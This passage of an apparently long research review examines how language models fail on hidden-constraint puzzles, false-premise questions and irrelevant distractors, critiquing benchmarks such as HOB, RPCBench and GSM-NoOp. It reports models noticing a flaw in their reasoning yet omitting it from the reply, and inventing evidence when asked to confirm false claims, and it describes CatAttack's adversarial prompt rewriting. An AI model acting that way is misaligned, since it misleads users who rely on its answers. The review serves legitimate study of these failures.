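The constraint had an effect, since every model favoured driving more for the car wash than for the coffee shop. But six models still favoured walking to the car wash at short distances, and Qwen3-32B did so even at a kilometre.

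The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 for the car wash and was at least 0.80 for the other two errands. A high correlation shows that the curves fall together, but not that the gap between them is constant. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres but only 4.9 on average, so its car wash curve is flatter than its coffee curve as well as lower. The results rule out a constraint that fully decides the answer, but not one that both lowers the curve and weakens the influence of distance.

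Price can have a similar effect to distance. In one test, Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service the user needed. The scores changed with price in much the same way with and without this constraint, but the shift between the two conditions was large enough that five of six models chose correctly at every price. A model can therefore answer correctly throughout a test without treating the constraint as decisive.

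### Why GPT-OSS-120B was right

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, as a model that applied the constraint would. But its score fell as the distance grew, and the constraint shifted that score by only 2.5 on average, hardly more than the 2.0 for GPT-OSS-20B, which failed. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded because it started closer to driving. It barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to change its answer.

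A falling curve alone wouldn't prove much, because a model could treat the constraint as decisive and still become more confident about driving as the trip got longer. The small shift and the weak preference for walking are better evidence. GPT-OSS-120B also favoured walking to the tyre shop at 10 metres, but this result seems less reliable as evidence because the answer key has the user drive on a flat tyre, which Li and colleagues use elsewhere as an example of a plan that breaks a necessary condition.

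GPT-OSS-120B wasn't reliably right in other formats either. In Wunderlich's test, it chose "drive" once in ten runs. That test used a slightly different distance and wording, but the more important difference may be that its models had to give reasons, while the decision score measures a preference before the model has written any. By that score, GPT-OSS-20B also favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which suggests that the word "walk" had an advantage in this format that was unrelated to the trip.

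### Five kinds of hidden constraint

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to see how far the problem extends beyond car washes. The core prompts are 142 everyday scenarios in which a tempting cue conflicts with a hidden constraint. The cue may be that an option is close, quick or cheap, or that its name sounds right for the job. Most of the other prompts are variants that strengthen or weaken the cue, make the constraint more explicit, or remove it.

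Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. Another run of a language model, Qwen3-32B, marked the answers, and two people who checked 300 of its marks agreed with them 89.7% of the time on average. On the 142 core scenarios, average accuracy was 84.2%, but it varied a great deal with the type of constraint:

| Constraint | What goes wrong if the model misses it | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
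|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The object isn't where it needs to be, such as the car at the car wash | 61.5 | 29.4–91.1 |
| Procedural | A step or time window is missed, such as a shop's opening hours | 81.7 | 72.9–90.0 |
| Scope | The business doesn't offer the service, such as tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9 | 73.9–92.6 |
| Capability | The method can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0 | 70.0–100 |
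| Validity | The plan breaks a necessary condition, such as driving on a flat tyre | 93.3 | 84.1–96.9 |

Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. GPT-5.4 scored 99.4% on capability but only 60.6% on presence. GPT-OSS-120B, which had seemed to pass the car wash question, scored 31.7% on presence and had the lowest overall accuracy of any model.

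The weakness on presence scenarios may come partly from their cues. Closeness was the hardest cue, at 74.0%, compared with 83.3% to 91.2% for the others. The presence scenarios use only cues about closeness or speed, so the benchmark can't fully separate difficulty with presence from a strong tendency to recommend walking short distances.

Tang (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller benchmark, *BrainBench*, which asked eight models whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street, and whether to walk or sail to a repair dock with a boat that needs fixing. The models averaged 40.0% on questions of this type, tied for the lowest score among 20 categories, and GPT-4o got none right. Each category has only five questions, so the exact figure means little.

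### Weaker cues and imperfect rewrites

If the cue causes the errors, weakening it should reduce them. HOB has 19 scenarios, each with strong, medium and weak versions of the cue. In one, the car wash is 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. Twelve of the 14 models improved at each step.

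This fits the distance curves, but framing may not account for the whole 14-point rise. Two miles is far enough to justify driving whether or not the car needs washing, so a model that never notices the constraint can still get the weak version right. The three car wash prompts also leave out the sentence saying that the user wants the car washed. Someone could have another reason to visit a car wash 50 metres away, but the answer key counts only "drive" as correct.

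HOB also includes versions of its problems with the constraint removed. In the car wash example, the user now wants to buy a gift card there, so walking is fine. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these rewrites than on the originals, and the average score was 73.9%. So some models may have got the originals right because they tend to choose the more cautious option, whether or not it is necessary.

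The rewrites can't settle this because they change too much. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by 10.2 words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs met the researchers' later standard for a minimal change. In the explicit version of the car wash scenario, the question itself changes to how to get the car to the car wash. Li and colleagues therefore used HOB only to show how widespread the errors are, and built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from closely matched pairs.

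### Evidence from inside two models

These behavioural results show how answers change with the prompt, but not whether a model that answers "walk" failed to register the constraint or registered it but didn't use it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined the internals of Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B to distinguish these two possibilities.

Researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell prompts with a hidden constraint from versions without it. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then ran each model on a prompt that stated the constraint outright, copied part of its internal activity, and inserted that into a run on the original prompt. This moved the log-odds towards the correct answer by 6.4 in Qwen3-14B, a large change, but had almost no effect in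 GPT-OSS-20B (−0.07).

The paper's title claims more than these results establish. The two versions of each prompt use different words, so a probe could tell them apart without detecting the constraint. Because the inserted activity came from a prompt that stated the constraint, the Qwen3-14B result shows that the model can use the constraint when it has that information, but not that it had worked out the constraint from the original question.

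### Whether newer models pass

By mid-2026, some newer models passed consistently and others still failed. Christopher Horrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, scored 51 runs on 3 May 2026, and 21 gave a wrong answer. Most runs used a shorter prompt, in which the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away. Each run used a new chat and counted only the first reply, according to the method page for *The Carwash Test*.

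Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 failed without extended reasoning, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it. The four responses without extended reasoning were identical, so the failures may share a cause in the ChatGPT service and shouldn't count as four independent results. GPT-5.2 did pass without extended reasoning when Horrocks used it through Microsoft Copilot, although the prompt there included extra instructions.

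Newer versions weren't always better. Mistral Medium 3.5 gave no correct answer in any of three modes, whereas its predecessor, Mistral 3, had been right in two of three. DeepSeek R1's result improved. In April it reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". In May it kept the right answer, which Horrocks attributes to an update. Each setting was run only once, so chance could explain either change, as Wunderlich's repeated runs show.

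Li and colleagues' evidence from July 2026 is firmer because they sampled each model seven times on 16 presence scenarios in CORE-100. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time. One scenario asked whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tyres put on a car. On average, the ten models chose "drive" in only 46% of their answers.

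None of these tests includes the models released in autumn 2026. A pass on the original question would now be weak evidence anyway, because its wording has been public since February.

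## Questions built on false premises

A question with a false premise contains an assumption that the model has to reject, unlike a prompt with a hidden constraint, where the model has to supply something left unstated. For example, "Why did the shop raise its prices last year?" assumes that prices rose, while "Did the shop raise its prices last year?" leaves that open. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. The question doesn't assert it, but any ordinary answer accepts it, so someone who knows that prices stayed the same has to correct the question instead of answering it. Hofstadter's question about when the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time works the same way, because giving a date accepts that the bridge was moved.

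Questions with false premises are fairly common in ordinary use. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found false presuppositions in about 13 of 100 questions from real chatbot conversations.

### Where the error can happen

A model may accept a false premise because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the error, and clearer wording can't fix that. A model that has the knowledge can still fail to check the premise against it. It can also detect the error while reasoning but not mention it in the reply, or mention it and then answer the question anyway.

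*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests models on requests to recommend something, such as a book or a restaurant, that contain a flaw. Seven of the eleven models produced readable reasoning, which showed whether a model had missed the flaw or had noticed it but didn't mention it. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the reasoning identified the flaw but the final reply didn't mention it. That is 26.9% of the responses whose reasoning identified the flaw and, the published figures imply, about half of all these models' replies that failed to mention one.

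Similar signs appear inside models that don't write out their reasoning. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes a passage about a Scottish election in which many key Labour figures were not returned to parliament. The question asks whose key figures did return. Ministral 3B, a small model, answered even though some of its internal components signalled that it shouldn't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same mismatch in reasoning models given unsolvable problems. An internal signal is weaker evidence than a written sentence, because the model may not have been able to use it.

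### A missing fact and an invented one

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, describes a passage about the Normans that doesn't mention how many settlements they controlled. When asked for that number, a model replies that the passage doesn't say. When the question begins "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants" and asks for the total, the model multiplies the two numbers and answers 4,800. The passage still doesn't support the figure of 12, but the model now has numbers to calculate with.

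The main experiment used school arithmetic problems. Madiraju added an invented premise to each question and varied whether the model could calculate with it. One problem asks how much money Jones makes in total but gives no price. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sells each item for 3 dollars, the model calculated 14 × 3 = 42 without comment.

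The design also varied whether the premise concerned a person in the problem or someone else, with 150 items for each of the four combinations. Madiraju counted a reply as flagged if it said the question couldn't be answered, and as committed if it gave an answer anyway. The table shows the results for premises about a person in the problem.

| Model | Flagged, inert premise (%) | Flagged, usable premise (%) | Committed, inert premise (%) | Committed, usable premise (%) |
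|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3 | 55.3 | 36.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7 | 74.0 | 18.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7 | 78.7 | 23.3 | 48.7 |

For both kinds of person, a usable premise lowered flagging by 8 to 30 points and raised committed answers by 9 to 37 points. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Flagging dropped less for the larger model in each family, but the largest had only 26 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about today's leading models.

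A reply can be both flagged and committed. For Gemma-4-26B with a usable premise, the two rates add up to 127.4%, so at least 27% of its replies stated that the question couldn't be answered and then answered it.

It is less clear whether the committed answers are errors. Madiraju points out that accepting a premise can be legitimate conditional reasoning. Someone who writes "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may be setting the terms of the problem, and the models weren't told to use only the original text. On that reading, 42 is correct. The premises also aren't false just because the text doesn't support them.

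People in conversation normally go along with a speaker's assumptions, which linguists call accommodation. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses this concept to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, as it would if it were reasoning conditionally.

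Two of Madiraju's other observations are harder to explain in this way. Some replies about the Normans claimed that the passage stated the invented figure, which is untrue on any reading. In another test, Madiraju either deleted an intermediate number from a worked solution or replaced it with a wrong one. Near the end of the solution, Gemma-4-E2B recovered the correct answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion but only 34.5% after a replacement. It could have checked the wrong number against the problem, but it flagged such numbers in only 34% of cases.

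The Norman example doesn't hold for every model. On questions about passages, Gemma-4-E2B flagged 94.7% of the missing facts when the question asked for them and 52.7% when the question asserted them. The two Qwen models flagged at least 96.7% of the asserted facts, which suggests that some models resist this kind of premise. Madiraju calls the Qwen results uninformative because both models started near the maximum, but their scores could still have fallen a long way.

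Madiraju also tried a prompt that made Gemma-4-E2B decide whether to answer, ask for clarification or reject the question before responding. The model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. The test covered only one such prompt on a very small model.

### Missed premises without general suspicion

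To check that models weren't simply objecting to everything, Chen and colleagues used 400 pairs of requests, each with a clean version and a corrupted one. In one pair, the user wants to have Sunday brunch at a restaurant called First Watch, and the supplied data list its Sunday hours as 7:00 to 14:30. The user asks in the clean version whether it will be open, and in the corrupted version says that it is closed on Sundays and asks for other suggestions.

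The eleven models gave 4,400 responses to clean requests and 4,400 to corrupted ones. They wrongly objected in 24 of the clean cases (0.55%) and detected the flaw in 2,176 of the corrupted ones (49.45%). Because they so rarely objected to clean requests, general suspicion can't explain the flaws they caught. They still missed about half the flaws, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a model checks premises well.

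The 49.45% figure covers several kinds of flaw, not only false premises. In the full benchmark of 4,623 requests, models detected 62.9% of premises that contradicted the request or the supplied data, and 76.8% of those that relied on unavailable information. They detected only 10.0% of missing necessary details.

The model may not need to object to some of those omissions. One user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and can support "my weight and the plates I'm using". The catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and no limit for the other. The answer key requires the model to point out that the user hasn't given a weight, but recommending the bench with the 600-pound limit would be sensible.

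*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small model that runs on the user's device. The model gave confident answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, but refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones.

Some models decline to answer far more often than others without being much better at telling when they should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions, which presuppose that one option is right. When the right option was present, the models declined between 0% (ChatGPT 5.6 Terra) and 63.0% (ChatGPT Astra) of the questions. Replacing it with a wrong option raised these shares by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

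Telling a model to check a question's premises can make it suspicious of premises in general, which it is not by default. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash individual presuppositions from patients' questions about cancer and asked whether each was true. It rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. With reasoning turned on, it rejected 98 of the false ones and accepted 25 of the true ones. Across several models and question sets, methods that did better on false presuppositions generally did worse on true ones. Under the assumption that 13% of questions contain a false presupposition, simply answering the question gave the best overall results.

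Smaller models can instead accept false premises too readily. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of them with false presuppositions. When researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B directly whether each premise was sound, its average score was 0.93 for sound premises and 0.84 for false ones. Qwen accepted nearly every premise and Gemini 3 Flash rejected too many, but both had trouble telling sound premises from false ones. If a model can't tell them apart even when asked directly, misleading wording isn't the main reason it fails.

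### How strongly the question states the assumption

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into queries at five levels of presupposition. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile (it is to the west). In the neutral query, the user asks whether the claim is true, and in the strongest, the user demands a report confirming it.

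The researchers tested six models with reasoning off, or nearly off, and with it on. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the six, judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, so it also judged its own replies. Qwen 3 8B then judged those replies again, and the two models largely agreed. The table shows how often two of the tested models correctly disagreed with false claims. For GPT-OSS 20B, "on" means its medium setting.

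| Wording | Gemini 2.5 Pro, off (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, on (%) | GPT-OSS 20B, off (%) | GPT-OSS 20B, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 82.9 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 78.8 |
| Mentions having heard it | 77.7 | 79.2 | 59.4 | 68.7 |
| Treats it as established and asks for evidence | 74.6 | 76.4 | 47.9 | 63.4 |
| Requests an article confirming it | 62.2 | 70.3 | 30.0 | 50.2 |
| Demands a report confirming it | 45.3 | 58.8 | 15.5 | 29.6 |

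Gemini 2.5 Pro's framing gap for the demand for a report is 37.6 points without reasoning and 25.2 with it, using the neutral query as the clear framing. Part of this gap may come from the change of task, since people can have good reasons to ask for one-sided writing. The third row avoids most of that problem. Its gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro are about 8 points in both modes, and its gaps for GPT-OSS 20B are 25 points without reasoning and 15 with it.

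Stronger wording also made models agree more often with true claims. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these claims rose from 80.4% with the neutral query to 94.1% with the demand. The wording pushes the model towards agreement whether or not the claim is true, and this would look like an improvement if a test contained only true claims.

A confidently stated falsehood is sometimes easy for a model to catch. In *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 prompts about health, finance and law. Each prompt begins with a phrase such as "As we know", followed by a false statement and a related question. They counted a reply as correct if a reader would realise from it that the statement was false. With meaningless responses excluded, Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest average accuracy of the six models, at 94.7%. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with model size.

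The score may be this high because the facts are familiar, or because the falsehood appears openly in the prompt before the question. Every prompt used the same confident style, so the experiment can't measure the effect of that confidence.

### Where the assumption appears

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) compares assumptions in different parts of a prompt, using 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics. In one legal case, a user wants to bring a small-claims action against a national chain whose local branch has closed. The correct category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". In one version, the question names the wrong category. In another, the question is neutral, but a premise such as the user's dissatisfaction with the shop points towards the wrong category. A third version includes both the premise and the question that names the wrong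 category.

These are leading questions more than false-premise questions, since the details they highlight can be true. Nine open-weight models answered them without written reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions for the smallest and largest models in three families.

| Model | Question names right option (%) | Question names wrong option (%) | Neutral question, misleading premise (%) | Misleading premise and wrong option (%) |
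|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 | 29.3 | 78.4 | 37.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6 | 47.7 | 77.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 34.3 | 76.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9 | 27.5 | 85.2 | 35.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 | 54.5 | 68.2 | 56.7 |

Naming the wrong option in a question lowered scores far more than adding a misleading premise to a neutral question. When the question already named the wrong option, adding the premise made little further difference, and most models scored slightly higher. Larger models' scores depended less on which option the question named. For Llama 3.1, the score gap between naming the right option and naming the wrong one shrank from 50 points at 8 billion parameters to 6 at 70 billion.

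The models scored 67% to 85% on questions with a misleading premise and 55% to 62% on neutral questions with no premise. A premise that points to the wrong answer shouldn't raise accuracy, so the questions with misleading premises are probably easier for some other reason. The results therefore don't show that a misleading premise is harmless.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

In Sathyanathan and colleagues' experiment, reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 points, but models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. Qwen 3 8B gained 12.5 points on false claims but lost 7 on true ones, so part of its gain came from a greater tendency to disagree rather than better judgement.

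Earlier evidence suggested that reasoning training makes models worse at handling unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. The questions fell into six categories, including false premises, missing details and questions with no known answer. A model counted as abstaining if it avoided a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem. Two models with added reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite final answer anyway.

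The 24% is an average over all the categories, and false premises may be an exception. o1 did better than GPT-4o on two datasets of questionable assumptions, but not overall. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer work also links reasoning to worse abstention on unanswerable requests in general. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found reasoning models relatively worse at abstaining than at answering, compared with their counterparts without reasoning training. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), higher reasoning settings made GPT-5.4 less likely to decline ambiguous or impossible robot instructions.

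These findings are consistent with each other if reasoning mainly makes models more decisive. To reject the claim about the Sphinx, a model must state definitely that the claim is wrong, and reasoning can help it recall the relevant fact. When a detail is missing, the model should reply that there is no definite answer yet, but a model trained to reach one may invent the detail. Sathyanathan and colleagues found fewer neutral replies with reasoning. On claims that were partly true and partly false, four of the six models did worse with reasoning, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 18.5% to 5.0%.

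They also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported false claims. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed uncertainty. In 43%, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

Chen and colleagues also divided each model's responses into ten equal groups by length of reasoning. Detection in the final reply rose from 56.0% in the shortest group to 62.9% in the seventh, then fell to 38.9% in the longest. Hard requests probably cause both long reasoning and missed flaws. After the researchers adjusted for the model, the type of flaw and the length of the input, detection levelled off instead of falling. Even then, models with very long reasoning were less likely to identify the exact flaw and respond to it well.

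## Irrelevant additions, wrong hints and longer reasoning

A model has to reject a false premise but only needs to ignore an irrelevant addition. In one problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the total is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

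Using an irrelevant number is the easiest of these errors to spot. A model may also shift towards an answer that the prompt suggests, or spend so much of its reasoning on the added text that it stops addressing the question.

### One extra sentence in school arithmetic

An earlier test, GSM-IC, comes from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023). They took 100 school arithmetic problems that language models could solve with at least one style of prompt, and added an irrelevant sentence just before the question. They varied the sentence's topic, names and numbers to produce 58,052 altered problems.

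Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, solved 95% of the original problems after seeing one worked example. It solved 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered problems. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic (63.1%) than when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size (80.7%).

In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost 8 dollars and last two months each, so a year's supply costs 48 dollars. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With one style of prompt, Codex multiplied 8 by 10 and then by 12 to get 960 dollars. With another, it multiplied 8 by 12 to get 96, without accounting for each bar lasting two months. An irrelevant sentence can therefore cause an error even if the model never uses the number in it.

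With the same prompt that gave 72.4%, Codex solved every altered version of only 6% of the problems. That figure makes Codex look weaker than it is, because the sample had about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 versions of only about 13% of the problems.

Codex could usually do the arithmetic. When Shi and colleagues collected 20 answers to each altered problem, at least one was right 99.7% of the time. With 20 attempts, some of those successes could be luck, but the most common answer was also right 88.1% of the time. Some of the original 23-point gap may also come from how they chose the problems. Codex may have been able to solve a few of them only in their exact original wording, so almost any extra sentence could have led to a wrong answer.

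Stronger models no longer have much trouble with GSM-IC. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that later reasoning models kept their high accuracy on it even when they reasoned at length.

The kiwi problem belongs to GSM-NoOp, a harder test with added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of each of 100 problems by changing names and numbers, then inserted these clauses. The table gives average accuracy, and the last column is the framing gap.

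| Model | Without the clause (%) | With the clause (%) | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, had the smallest gaps, but o1-preview still made some striking mistakes. In one problem, Liam is buying school supplies, and the model has to work out how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, the total at the listed prices. o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year.

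Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. They suggest that models subtract the small kiwis because similar training problems required subtraction. But that habit is often sensible, since school problems rarely include irrelevant details, and the word "but" before the five small kiwis makes them seem relevant.

A few of the items are also ambiguous. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is 60 dollars, the difference for the whole purchase. Both o1 models answered 39 dollars, the difference for the food left after the donation. A person could easily read the "if" the same way.

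### Advice, cats and a suggested answer

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would raise a reasoning model's error rate on any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, used GPT-4o to rewrite problems repeatedly to try to make DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without reasoning training, get them wrong. It succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, and about 114 of those rewrites also led the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to wrong answers. When the researchers checked these by hand, only 60% kept the original meaning.

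They picked three sentences from the valid rewrites that could follow any problem, then tested them on 225 new problems. The table shows each model's error rate with these sentences added, as a multiple of its usual error rate.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of your earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
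| Could the answer possibly be around 175? | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Wrong with at least one of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The cat sentence that made the study famous had no measurable effect on R1. Rajeev and colleagues still write in their summary that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, and The Decoder's *cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* repeats the claim that such phrases triple error rates.

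The threefold increase is also weaker evidence than it looks. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate for one attempt and errors are independent, three attempts with no added sentence would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, but the comparison still needs a baseline with three attempts. The rates for single sentences are fairer. Even there, the doubling of R1's error rate is a rise from about three wrong answers in 225 to about seven.

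The published examples show how a model can use an irrelevant addition in its calculation. In one, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the cost in 10 months, so monthly revenue is 2,500 + 1,500 = $4,000. When the savings advice was added, the model answered $4,625. That would be correct if Kim saved 20% of the profit and used only the rest to recover the cost, because 2,500 ÷ 0.8 = 3,125, and 3,125 + 1,500 = 4,625. The model seems to have treated general advice as a condition of the problem.

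The example for the suggested answer is less convincing. In the problem, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's weight. Rajeev and colleagues list a change from 171.43 to 160 as an error caused by the hint of 175. But 160 is correct, because Jim weighs 40 pounds and 160 − 3 × 40 is 40, a quarter of 160. A higher error rate alone doesn't establish that R1 anchors on the hint. If it does, its wrong answers should move closer to 175.

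The additions also made some responses longer. R1's response was more than 1.5 times its original length in 28% of cases, compared with 16.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Response length varies between runs even without the additions. Longer responses cost more to generate, even when the answer is correct.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to identify a sentence as irrelevant, but also more chances to use it. Gema and colleagues built tasks to find out when the second effect is stronger. They call a fall in accuracy with longer reasoning "inverse scaling", a term first used for tasks on which larger models do worse.

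In their simplest task, they told the model, for example, "You have an apple and an orange" and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Between the statement and the question, they inserted one to five distractors, which were either statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning. In the natural setup, they didn't specify an amount, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Ranking responses within each question prevents hard questions from distorting the result, but a response can still be long because the model was already confused. The controlled setup is better evidence that length causes errors, although a request to think very hard may itself suggest that the question is difficult.

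Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect on the counting task with little or no reasoning, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural setup with five probability statements, but not in the controlled setup. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with the probability statements, perhaps partly because it wrote less. With the code distractors, its accuracy started lower and improved as it reasoned longer in the controlled setup.

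The readable reasoning shows how the Claude models went wrong. They noticed the distractors and considered the simple answer, but then went back to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt, which would be a good approach to an exam question where every number matters.

o3 had more trouble with questions that resembled a famous puzzle. One says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Adding distractors raised o3's accuracy on these questions, which Gema and colleagues explain by saying that the extra text hid the resemblance to the birthday paradox. It's an ingenious test, because a model that is simply distractible should do worse with more distractors.

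The contrast between the two developers' models doesn't always hold. Claude Opus 4 and R1 also recognised the famous puzzles and tried to apply the puzzles' complicated solutions, and extra distractors tended to help them too. In the natural setup, o4-mini, from the same series as o3, got worse with longer reasoning on the ordinary counting task with probability statements. The explanation for o3 is inferred from its scores, since OpenAI doesn't show the model's full reasoning.

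In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included 16 examples of students and their grades, its predictions tracked study hours closely at every reasoning length.

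The other task used logic puzzles in which the model has to use a list of clues to work out who has which property. In the natural setup, nearly all the models did worse in their longer responses. In the shortest responses, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they kept testing new possibilities and doubting deductions they had already made.

These results show that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is, because Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to produce it. They found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic tests.

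*DNR Bench* provides weaker evidence against longer reasoning. Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 prompts that need only a short reply, such as questions about a report that doesn't exist. GPT-4o got 42% of the unanswerable prompts right and R1 got none. But the scores count only answers given within 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A model that reasons at length can reach that limit before it answers, so the scores measure brevity as much as judgement.

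### Irrelevant documents and conversations

In practice, distracting text often comes from a search tool or an earlier conversation. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Lost in the Noise* by adding three kinds of text to 11 existing tests: random documents, random chat histories, and passages written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chat histories and 48.0 with passages resembling the question.

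Their most dramatic figure, a drop of about 80% for a small version of R1, is due in large part to their use of the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero can pull down sharply. This model's score on one customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

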